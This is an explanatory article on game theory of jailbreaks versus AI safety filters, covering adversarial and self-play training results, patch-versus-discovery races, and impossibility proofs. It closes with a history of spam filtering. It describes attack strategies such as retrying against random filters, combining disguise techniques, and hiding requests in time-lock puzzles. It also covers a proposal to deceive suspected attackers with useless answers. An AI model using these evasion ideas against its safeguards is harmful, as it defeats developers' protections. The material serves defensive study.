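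The attacker imitates only the most rewarding kinds of ordinary user behaviour. If a fraction P of ordinary users behave in a certain way, the attacker does so with probability P × (*f*/*c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*, except at the ends of the range. At this probability, the harm the defender prevents by blocking the behaviour equals the loss from false positives.

Dritsoula and colleagues' model fits fake news or malicious apps, which do some of their harm before anyone removes them. It doesn't fit email, as they point out, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. Among AI safeguards, the model is closer to monitoring and account bans than to a filter that stops an answer before the user sees it.

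Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, removed this restriction. In their model, the rewards for detected and undetected attacks can take any values, so it covers spam and bank fraud. It also allows for several types of attacker, where the defender knows how common each type is but not which type sent a given message. Equilibria again require randomising.

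The optimal filter in effect sets a ceiling, G, on each type of attacker's expected gain. If an attacker gains *u* when a message gets through and loses *d* when it is blocked, the filter has to block the message with probability at least (*u* − G)/(*u* + *d*). If there are several types of attacker, the filter uses the highest of these probabilities. In the two-disguise game, where *d* is 0, a ceiling of 1/3 means blocking A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, which is the solution found above. A lower ceiling requires more blocking and thus produces more false positives, so the developer has to balance attackers' gains against false positives.

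Because the game is essentially zero-sum, this filter also minimises the developer's worst-case loss. It therefore remains optimal even if the attacker learns the probabilities in advance, as in a Stackelberg game. The proof assumes that each attacker type's gain equals the developer's loss or a fixed multiple of it. Jailbreaks often violate this assumption, as the one that led to Fable 5's suspension did.

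### Can alternating updates reach an equilibrium?

Developers usually look at recent attacks, retrain, and wait for new attacks, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies an automated version of this called adversarial training. A program alters the data in the way that most harms the current classifier's performance, retrains the classifier on the altered data, and repeats.

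A feature might average +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with an adversary who can shift it by up to 0.5. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the averages to −0.3 and +0.3. Retraining on this data makes the weight negative. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, to +0.7 and −0.7, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier, this flipping goes on forever if there are enough weak features like this one, the adversary can shift each by more than twice its average, and the penalty for large weights is high enough. The game still has a Nash equilibrium that doesn't require randomising. In it, the classifier gives zero weight to every feature whose average the adversary can push to zero or beyond, and relies on the rest. A stable filter can therefore exist even when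 the flipping never ends. In this case the developer can find one by training each candidate against the alterations that would hurt that candidate most, instead of those that hurt its predecessor.

The two-disguise game is harder because no fixed filter is stable. Balcan and colleagues review older results showing that, in zero-sum games, certain learning rules that consider all of the opponent's past moves, not just the last one, bring each side's average play to an equilibrium. The current choices may still keep cycling. To benefit from this, a developer would have to deploy the average rather than always running the newest filter, for example by choosing at random among past versions.

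### Training a model against itself

Since 2025, several groups have used this kind of game to train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate model acts as judge, and the defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request. The model learns both roles from the scores through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

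Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. They assume that a refusal scores 0. Since the defender can always refuse, its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, and the game wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

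Wen, He and colleagues (*MAGIC*, 2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models because they expect the opposing goals to interfere with each other in a single model. They also use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender's response must be optimal for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The guarantee then covers each answer the defender might give, not only the average over its answers. It holds only if a safe fallback, such as a refusal, is available for every prompt.

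A model that refuses everything satisfies these guarantees, so they don't show that a model can be both safe and useful. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, which can be wrong. Nobody has shown that the training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable and approximate it by updating the two models in turn, a kind of procedure that can cycle for ever even with a linear classifier. Natasha Jaques, one of Liu's co-authors, includes this condition when she presents the work in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), but "provably" in the title applies only to the idealised game.

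Some of the measured gains are large, whether or not the contest settles down. Across five models and 14 benchmarks, Liu and colleagues reduced attack success by up to 95%. Their attacker also found 17.8% more diverse attacks than one that trained against a fixed defender and tended to repeat itself. Jaques reports that refusals rose by only 5%. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when Wen and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

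| Test | Original model | Liu and colleagues' method | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests (WildGuardTest) | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Strongest of five automated attack methods | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Attacks over several turns, up to ten strategies | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

MAGIC almost eliminated successful attacks on the first test, but an attacker who could hold a conversation and try ten strategies still succeeded 85% of the time. Wen and colleagues used the same judge for training and for the tests on the two sets of disguised requests, so part of the gain on those sets may come from fitting that judge. A different model judged the automated attacks, where the improvement was smaller.

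It is also unclear how much the game contributes. When Wen and colleagues trained the defender against an attacker that didn't learn, only 12.7% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, fewer than with the full method, in which the attacker keeps learning. The defender trained with the full method answered 96.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 91.6% when the attacker didn't learn and 49.6% when there was no attacker. So an attacker that keeps learning seems mainly to reduce false positives, though somewhat more attacks succeed.

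Wen and colleagues saw signs that the contest was settling down. They tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and found that the attacker improved early on but then had increasing trouble finding better attacks. Given the results on longer conversations, the defender had probably reached a balance with the one attacker it trained against. Wen and colleagues note that what the attacker explores depends heavily on its initial training and capacity.

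### Objections to random filters

A filter should often watch for every disguise all the time. The two-disguise game rules this out, but a real developer can run several checks on the same request. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the filter can check for any number of attacks, and randomising still helps because always blocking a suspicious kind of message would stop too many legitimate ones.

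Others doubt that attackers behave as the theory assumes. Dritsoula and colleagues reply that studies have found athletes mixing their plays roughly as an equilibrium predicts, presumably from experience rather than calculation. Their better argument is that the defender doesn't need a rational opponent, because the equilibrium filter limits the expected loss whatever the attacker does. But it gives up the chance to exploit a predictable attacker. If someone always uses disguise B, a filter that always checks for B loses nothing, while the random filter loses 1/3. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest catching such attackers first and randomising against the rest.

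The limit on losses also depends on knowing what each attack is worth. Suppose disguise B is worth 0.8 instead of the assumed 0.5. A filter that watches A two-thirds of the time then loses up to 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the ideal mixture and 0.8 for a filter that always watches A. The loss is only modestly above the ideal, even though the error in B's value is large.

Repeated attempts are a more serious problem for AI developers. A spammer sends millions of messages and cares about the average result, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. If failed attempts carry no penalty, this attacker can keep sending disguise A until the random filter happens to be watching for B, which takes three attempts on average. The attacker then gets the full answer, worth 1, whereas a filter that always watched for A would have limited the attacker to 0.5. Permanently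 assigning each account one version of the filter doesn't solve this, because the attacker can try both disguises and expect to gain 2/3.

Randomising therefore works against such an attacker only if each attempt reduces the attacker's payoff enough, for instance because the developer closes accounts after a blocked request. If the reduction is less than 1/3, the attacker does best to keep trying until the full answer arrives, and the fixed filter is the better choice. Between 1/3 and 1/2, only the random filter deters the attacker, and above 1/2 both filters do.

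## Can a developer find and fix jailbreaks faster than attackers find new ones?

In the games so far, the attacker chooses from a fixed list of disguises. Real attackers also invent new ones, so the contest is partly a race in which the developer tries to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find and use them.

Two papers from 2026 make opposite predictions about the race between developers and attackers. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a developer who keeps testing and repairing will eventually fix every weakness in a finite set. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker's success rate approaches 100% as the number of possible combinations of techniques grows. Both results depend on their assumptions, most importantly on whether a fix for one attack also stops others.

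### Closing a finite set of weaknesses

Majumdar and Chavan start with N attacks that work. In each round, the developer tests the system, finds some of the attacks that still work and repairs the system against them. They make three assumptions:

- Each attack that still works has a probability of at least ε of turning up in the next round of testing.
- The developer successfully repairs every weakness it finds.
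- Later updates never undo a repair.

An attack then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so the developer is certain to finish eventually. This takes at most N/ε rounds on average.

This bound is very loose. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.001, it allows a million rounds, while a tighter bound from the same proof allows about 7,900. If each test draws one of the 1,000 attacks at random, finding them all takes 7,485 tests on average. When *k* attacks are still open, a test hits one of them with probability *k*/1,000, so the next find takes 1,000/*k* tests on average. Adding up these waits from *k* = 1,000 down to *k* = 1 gives 7,485.

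Closing the last 10% of the weaknesses takes more than two-thirds of the testing. The developer closes the first 500 of the 1,000 weaknesses in about 693 tests, but the last 100 take about 5,187.

The assumption about ε is a strong one. If testers find at most one attack per round, the probabilities of finding each open attack add up to at most 1, so ε can't be larger than 1/N. If every wording counts as a separate attack, N is enormous. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to fill a 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Most of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰ is a working jailbreak, a developer who closed a million of them every second would need about three million years to close them all, so eventual success would have little practical value.

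A developer can be sure of eventually finding an attack even if the weekly chance of finding it falls, as long as it doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose the chance of finding a particular attack in week *t* is 1/*t*, starting in the second week. The chance that the attack is still open after week *n* is 1/*n*, which falls toward zero. If the chance of finding it is 1/*t*² instead, the attack has a 50% chance of staying open forever. A developer who keeps an old testing method but uses it less and less may therefore never find some of the weaknesses that only this method can reveal.

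Repaired weaknesses may also reopen, since Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a model's earlier safety training. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance per week of closing each open weakness, and each closed one has a 1% chance per week of reopening. The share of weaknesses that are open will then settle at about 9%, even if the developer keeps making repairs.

To prevent this, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every past attack as a test and rerunning all the tests before each update. Because a model's answers vary, seeing an attack fail once proves little. The attack must fail 299 times in a row for the developer to be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time. The developer should also test whether the system answers harmless requests, because neither the other tests nor the theorem accounts for false positives.

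### When new attacks keep appearing

The set of possible attacks grows when a developer lets a model read longer documents or use new tools. Majumdar and Chavan extend their theorem to this case. The developer still closes each attack eventually if the chance of finding it stays above some positive number once the attack becomes possible. But the developer may never have all of them closed at once. In the simplest example, the attacks form an endless numbered list, and the developer closes attack 1 in the first round, attack 2 in the second, and so on. Infinitely many attacks are still open after every round.

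In a more realistic example, five new weaknesses appear every week, and the developer has a 10% chance per week of closing each one. An average weakness lasts ten weeks, so about 50 are open at any time. If the developer doubles the chance to 20%, about 25 are open. An attacker who is willing to use any weakness can search for all of these, so it matters little that each will close soon. The likely result is a steady rate of successful attacks, which the developer can lower but not bring to zero just by closing weaknesses faster.

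### Combining techniques

Wu and colleagues study one way the set of attacks can grow. Their attacker has an intent, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and hides it by combining *k* techniques from a set S. The set of all such combinations is S^(k), which contains |S^(k)| combinations. The share of attacks with intent *i* is p(i), and the share with the most common intent is max p(i).

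The developer has a budget of *c* units of effort. One unit blocks one combination for one intent every time, and half a unit blocks it half the time. The attacker sees how well the developer has defended each combination and uses the weakest. If effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other, and the budget isn't large enough to cover every combination, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

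1 − (*c*/|S^(k)|) × max p(i).

Since the attacker always picks the weakest combination, any extra protection for the others is wasted, so the developer should spread its effort evenly, giving each combination *c*/|S^(k)| units. If there are several intents, the developer minimises its average loss by putting all its effort into the most common one and leaving the rest undefended.

For example, suppose there is one intent, so that max p(i) = 1, and the developer has a budget of 50 against 67 techniques.

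| Techniques per attack | Combinations | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2,211 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 0.999 |

The developer would need a budget of 1,650, 33 times as large, to hold attackers who use pairs of techniques to the same 0.25 success rate. Attackers also succeed more often when the developer has many intents to guard against. With ten equally common intents, the success rate is 0.93 even for attackers who use single techniques.

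The formula treats every successful jailbreak as equally useful, although disguises tend to make answers worse. In an extended version of the game, Wu and colleagues let usefulness fall towards zero as the attacker adds techniques, and show that beyond a certain number, adding more leaves the attacker worse off. If each technique removes 30% of the remaining usefulness, the attacker's expected payoff in the example is 0.18 with one technique, 0.48 with two and 0.34 with three. Two techniques remain better than one unless each removes more than about 74%. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4. One removed about half of the model's edge over guessing, which is below that threshold, and the other removed about 85%, which is above it.

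Wu and colleagues also propose a way to avoid defending so many combinations. The developer sometimes answers a harmful request with something harmless and useless, which makes a well-defended combination look weak. The attacker then concentrates on that combination, so the developer has to defend only one per intent. In the example, this would take one unit of the budget instead of 2,211.

This should work best against people who can't check the answers. An expert would soon notice the useless answers and try something else. The developer would also mislead any legitimate user whose request it misjudged, which seems worse than an open refusal.

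### Does one fix stop related attacks?

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the developer needs far fewer tests when fixes generalise. Suppose the 1,000 attacks fall into 10 families of 100, and fixing any member of a family closes the whole family. With random draws, the developer finishes after about 29 tests instead of 7,485. Even if each fix closes the family only half the time, about 59 tests are enough. The time needed now depends on the number of families, although a family that testers rarely come across can stay open for a long time.

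Wu and colleagues represent the same idea with a table of numbers, the transfer matrix T. Each entry gives the protection against combination *s* that the developer gets from one unit of effort on combination *t*. The pessimistic formula applies if effort on a combination protects only against that combination.

The next table shows the attacker's success rate if a fix for one pair of techniques also works, at reduced strength, against the 130 other pairs that share a technique with it. There are still 67 techniques, and the budget is still 50.

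| Strength against related pairs | Attacker's success rate with pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 39% |
| One third | 0% |

With this kind of transfer, adding a third technique can make an attack less likely to succeed. At a transfer strength of 10%, attacks with three techniques succeed only 35% of the time, because each shares a technique with thousands of others, so more of the developer's fixes also work against it.

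The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. If every combination needs its own fix, Majumdar and Chavan's developer also has too many fixes to make. Wu and colleagues' attacker, in turn, loses the advantage of combining techniques if fixes generalise widely. The outcome depends on whether each fix covers more combinations as their number grows. Wu and colleagues think that real fixes generalise only to a limited extent. If one unit of effort gives at most L units of protection, added up over all combinations, an attacker with a single intent succeeds at least 1 − *c*L/|S^(k)| of the time, which approaches 100% as the number of combinations grows.

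A fix for one wording, or for one exact combination of techniques, probably blocks few other attacks. A filter that recognises a technique wherever it appears blocks many more. A filter that checks the model's answers may do better still, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker disguised the request, as long as the answer is recognisably harmful.

The papers also treat time differently. Wu and colleagues' budget is a fixed total, while Majumdar and Chavan's repairs accumulate. A developer who could add 50 lasting fixes every month would cover all 2,211 pairs of techniques in less than four years, even without any transfer. Covering the 47,905 combinations of three techniques would take about 80 years, so accumulation alone isn't enough once attackers combine three techniques.

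Han and Zhu give a small example of partial transfer, in which each fix also protected against similar jailbreaks but the attacker could still find different ones. They model a conversation as a game tree, in which each message or reply leads to a new branch. Their defence explores nearby branches in advance and blocks any message close in meaning to a jailbreak it has encountered or simulated. They say a conversation has reached a local equilibrium when small changes to a blocked message rarely succeed. In a test on DeepSeek-V3, their strongest automated attacker found an average of 79 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39 with it.

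### Can a fixed filter stop everything?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no filter can be designed to catch every jailbreak from the start, so a developer cannot avoid the race that way. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

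The proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are infinitely many harmful prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for any *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many harmful prompts.

Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found this one, and print the prompt. The program would need about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number of bits for its other instructions. If *n* is large, the total is far less than *n* bits, so a short program would print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any harmful prompt, even though the statement is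 true of infinitely many.

This is a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs, and it does not show that every filter can be jailbroken. A filter can block a message without knowing the shortest program that prints it, and a filter that blocks everything lets no jailbreak through. The proof also does not show whether the prompts would get useful answers from a model, or how hard they would be to find. Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no recipe.

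Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous and people can express the same intention in endlessly many ways, so a finite set of rules is unlikely to anticipate them all without also blocking much harmless text. Real models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so a complete list of harmful inputs could exist in principle, but there are far too many possible inputs to check.

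The result concerns a fixed filter, but developers can update theirs. In Majumdar and Chavan's example with the endless numbered list, the filter is incomplete in every round, yet it blocks each particular attack from some round onwards. Vassilev recommends that developers search for new attacks and keep updating their filters.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want filters to use much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can leave a filter unable to detect some jailbreaks. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers. Cryptographers generally believe such puzzles exist, although nobody has proved it.

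In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in text that looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that takes much less time than the model can't solve it. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it has to let both through or block both.

Ball and colleagues prove that models with this weakness exist by constructing one that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. They acknowledge that such behaviour may be contrived, so the theorem doesn't show that the models people use today have the same weakness. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, such as the one a thief used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A milder version of the problem seems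 likely in practice, since a capable model may understand a disguise that confuses a small filter.

The theorem covers only filters that read the prompt and have no access to the model's internal state. A developer could get around it by examining that state or by using a filter as powerful as the model. The more powerful filter would roughly double the computation, whereas Sharma and colleagues' filters added 23.7%, and the developer would have to make sure that the filter is itself trustworthy.

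A developer can also filter the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the limits of this approach, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognise from the text, such as a complex cost-cutting plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Weapon-making instructions that a person without expertise could follow are probably closer to this case, because an answer too obscure for a good filter to understand would usually be too obscure for the attacker. The theorem seems more worrying for people who distrust the model itself than for people who worry about jailbreaks.

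### The race to find one weakness

Since some weakness may always remain, a developer can try to make searching for it unprofitable. When NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June 2026, it quoted him saying the goal is an "economic equilibrium" in which attackers can't afford to keep trying. Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game to derive a condition for this kind of deterrence.

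The game models a single weakness that neither side has found yet. The developer commits to a discovery rate *m*, at which it finds and closes the weakness before anyone uses it, and a repair rate μ, at which it closes the weakness once attackers have exploited it. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an amount of effort *a*. Each unit of effort costs *c*_A and adds *r* to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. The attacker gains *v* per unit of time while it can use the weakness.

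Both sides' waiting times are exponential, so the chance of finding the weakness in the next hour does not depend on how long the search has lasted. The attacker then finds it first with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns against treating a formula like this as an equilibrium, because it contains no choices or payoffs and leaves out what happens after the discovery.

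Majumdar and Chavan add these missing parts. An attacker who wins the race can use the weakness for an average time of 1/μ, which is worth *v*/μ. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c*_A*a*.

More effort raises the chance of winning, but by less and less. The attacker should stop at the point where one more unit would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

*vrm* / (μ(*ra* + *m*)²) = *c*_A.

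Let θ = *vr*/*c*_A, which measures how attractive the attack is. It rises with the benefit and with the attacker's skill at searching, and falls with the cost of effort. Solving the equation gives *ra* + *m* = √(θ*m*/μ), so the attacker's best response is

*a* = (√(θ*m*/μ) − *m*)/*r*,

or no effort at all if this is negative. The developer wins the race with probability *m*/(*ra* + *m*), and substituting the solution gives the probability that the attacker wins:

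1 − √(*m*μ/θ).

This reaches zero when *m*μ = θ. At that point, even the first unit of effort costs as much as its expected return, so a rational attacker doesn't start.

In this example, *r* = *c*_A = 1 and *v* = 4, so θ = 4, and time is measured in months. If *m* = μ = 1, the developer needs an average of one month to find the weakness and one month to close it after an attack. The attacker's best response is to search as fast as the developer, so each side finds the weakness first half the time. The table shows the results for other rates.

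| Discovery rate *m* | Repair rate μ | Attacker's effort | Attacker wins | Average months of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker's chance of winning depends only on the product *m*μ, so doubling either rate reduces it by the same amount. Faster repair also shortens the attacks that succeed. To deter the attacker, the developer has to double both rates or quadruple one, and whether this is worth the money depends on how much harm an attack would do.

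The number of attempts can be a misleading measure of safety. When the developer raises its discovery rate from 0.25 to 1, the attacker searches harder to keep up, but the attacker's chance of success falls from 75% to 50%. A developer that counted only attempts would conclude that safety had got worse.

Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration. Nobody knows θ for real attackers, and it surely differs between them. A developer with *m*μ = 4 deters an attacker with θ = 4, but one who values the attack four times as much still wins half the time. The result also applies to only one weakness at a time. An attacker who wins 29% of such races has about a 97% chance of winning at least one of ten, if the races are independent.

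### When repair comes too late

In this model, the attacker's benefit grows the longer the weakness stays open. That assumption fits a criminal who uses a jailbroken model for fraud week after week, but not someone who needs a single set of instructions for a weapon. Once that person has the instructions, fixing the weakness does not reduce their benefit.

If the model is changed so that the attacker gets the whole benefit V immediately, V replaces *v*/μ in the expected profit, and the developer deters the attacker only if *m* is at least V*r*/*c*_A. The repair rate is no longer in the condition, so faster repair cannot make up for slower discovery. With V = 4 and the other numbers as before, the developer has to find weaknesses four times as fast as in the starting case.

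Repair can still stop the next person from using the same jailbreak, and account bans can make further attempts harder. But for the most catastrophic harms, a developer should put much more weight on finding weaknesses before attackers do than the product *m*μ suggests. Majumdar and Chavan similarly point out that learning from incidents can prevent a repeat but comes after the first harm.

### If AI speeds up both sides

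AI helps people find weaknesses as well as fix them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against the printing software PaperCut in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents and broke into a first real target in under four hours.

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker's chance of winning stays the same if both sides search twice as fast, because doubling *r* and *m* also doubles θ and *m*μ. If the developer also repairs twice as fast, the attacker's chance falls from 50% to 29% in the example with *m* = μ = 1.

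Cosandal and colleagues reach a less reassuring result for software, using a model in which new flaws keep appearing, each flaw waits in a queue for repair, and attackers who are using a flaw attract others. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than the developer can discover flaws and more slowly than it can work through the queue. In their example, attackers multiply at a net rate of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for repair, and each flaw leads to 34 attacks on average.

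They then double the rates at which each flaw attracts attackers, along with the developer's rates of discovery and patching. Discovery rises to 0.50, but the growth rate of attackers rises to 0.55, so the average number of attacks becomes infinite. Growth more than triples because it equals the rate at which attackers attract others, which doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, minus the rate at which they leave, which stays at 0.25. Repair, at 1.20, is now easily fast enough, but it doesn't help with flaws the developer hasn't discovered.

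The average is infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the crowd of attackers keeps growing. No real crowd grows forever, and in a second version of the model, where interest in each flaw fades, the average is finite. The first version still seems relevant to jailbreaks that spread online, because a developer that is slow to notice one may face many more people using it by then. Majumdar and Chavan's game has a single attacker, so it leaves out this growth.

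The outcome also depends on how many steps each side must complete. *The Oracle's Gambit*, which also concerns software flaws, uses benchmark results to estimate how often AI models succeed at each step of attack and defence. Defensive steps succeed more often, but the defender has more of them to complete, and this cancels the advantage. For example, a developer that must find a flaw, write a fix and test it, with a 40% chance of completing each step per round, needs 7.5 rounds on average. An attacker who must only find the flaw and write an attack needs 6.7 rounds on average, even with a 30% chance per step. The estimates also suggest that the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview helped attackers more than defenders.

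Parts of this disadvantage should be smaller for jailbreaks. A software company has to send its fix to customers, who may take weeks to install it, and attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the filter for everyone at once without publishing the change. It still has to check that the new filter doesn't block too many legitimate requests, which may be the slowest step.

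## How did spam and spam filters change each other?

Email providers have been in a similar race with spammers since the 1990s. Collectors have kept millions of old spam messages, and old versions of some filters are still available, so researchers can check which tactics worked and for how long.

### Rules and blocklists

The first filters used hand-written rules, which worked because early spam was easy to recognise. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) describes subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and messages addressed to "nobody". Developers wrote rules to discard these messages, and then rules that searched the text for words like "viagra". Spammers responded by putting punctuation inside such words or splitting them with formatting code invisible to the reader.

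These disguises took spammers little effort, but some were easy to detect. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so Hotmail could counter every version of the trick by treating the codes themselves as a sign of spam, and by 2004 spammers had stopped using them. Spammers had many more ways to split words with invisible formatting, and some were hard to detect, so no single fix stopped them all. That trick grew from 7% of Hotmail's spam in 2003 to 15% in 2004.

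Some rules went out of date because the people who wrote them assumed that spam wouldn't change. Brunton's *Spam* (2013) describes an early filter whose designers expected junk mail to arrive at night, without attachments, and almost never from university addresses. Within about a decade, these assumptions were useless or misleading. SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up scores from hundreds of rules, penalised every message sent in 2010 because an old rule treated that year as far in the future.

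Blocklists identify spam by the sending computer's internet address, which is harder to disguise than the text. When an address sends spam, the list's operator adds it, and providers that use the list refuse its mail. But losing an address was only a small setback for spammers. Most lists updated hourly in 2007, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was blocked. Others rented hijacked home computers for as little as $3 each per month.

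Blocklists could also block a lot of legitimate mail, since an innocent sender may share or inherit a listed address. In 2002, many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spammers sent huge amounts of mail through them. Fawcett reports that some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries.

### Filters that learn

Researchers published naive Bayes spam filters in 1998, but the idea only became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published an essay called "A Plan for Spam" in 2002. Brunton thinks false positives partly explain the delay. One early filter blocked 1.16% of legitimate messages. Graham reported 0.03%, though only for his own mail, which his filter had learned from. Other programmers soon released more than 30 filters of this kind, and the large email services began to adopt them.

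Graham's argument was partly economic. He reasoned that spammers can forge almost everything about a message except the sales pitch, and that filters would deter them from sending the pitch if they made it unprofitable. However, spammers first responded with more disguise. They learned which words to avoid and padded their messages with ordinary English words to make them look innocent.

This meant that filters took much more work to maintain. Microsoft had trained its first spam filter on mail from 20 users and then left it unchanged for many months, during which words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. It had also moved to learning methods that could let through half as much spam as a naive Bayes filter, and it could train a new filter on a million messages in about an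 hour.

Spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until some got through, much as the attacker does in Lowd and Meek's model. Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well when tested on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment.

Providers also compared incoming messages with known spam, which they collected in trap accounts that no legitimate sender would write to. This forced spammers to make each copy slightly different. To get past both kinds of filter, some put the sales pitch in a picture and surrounded it with random, harmless text. Software that reads text in pictures was too slow to run on every message.

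At first, most of these pictures were on websites and the emails only linked to them. When providers blocked linked pictures, spammers attached them instead. Providers then looked for identical attachments, so spammers randomly varied the pictures and sometimes cut them into pieces. Each move made messages larger or harder to produce, but none ended the contest.

It is unclear how common image spam became. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) studied 5.5 million spam messages that Bruce Guenter collected in trap accounts between 1998 and 2013. Fewer than 5% had image attachments in any year. They suggest that spammers had little reason to send pictures once services such as Gmail hid them by default. By 2013, about 80% of the spam in the archive was simple text, often with links. Some of those links went to legitimate sites such as Facebook, which gave filters more to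 check.

### Checking the sender

Because spammers can disguise a message in many ways, email providers put more weight on who sent it. Two systems from the 2000s, SenderID and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), let the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it claims, such as a bank's. Almost 40% of legitimate email complied with SenderID by 2007.

When SenderID first came out, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because anyone can register a new domain and authenticate it. Authentication was still useful. It shows where a message comes from, not whether it is spam, and its main benefit is that a domain can earn a reputation that others can't easily borrow by forging its name. In the terms of the earlier models, a good reputation is a feature that is hard to fake, because earning one takes time and a record of sending mail that people want.

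In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone who sends around 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Bulk senders also have to let people unsubscribe with one click and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. A spammer can authenticate a new domain in minutes, but the complaint limit is harder to get around because it depends on the recipients.

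Spammers can get around all of these defences by using somebody else's good reputation. *Spam and phishing in 2025*, a report by the security company Kaspersky, describes spammers who put their message in a Google Forms survey and then enter the victim's email address when they fill it in. Google's servers send the victim a notification, which looks authentic to most filters. Other spammers created an organisation on OpenAI's developer platform, put their message in the organisation's name, and invited victims to join. An email provider can hardly block all mail from Google, so the company whose service is misused has to fix the problem.

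### Old filters on new spam

In 2010, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues measured how long a filter's advantage usually lasts. For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, they ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off blocklists and other outside information because they couldn't reconstruct what the lists had contained in earlier years, so their results apply only to the content rules.

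SpamAssassin's developers replaced these rules quickly. Of the 655 rules in the October 2002 version, only 308 remained the following July. In every version except the newest, the new rules matched less and less spam after their release.

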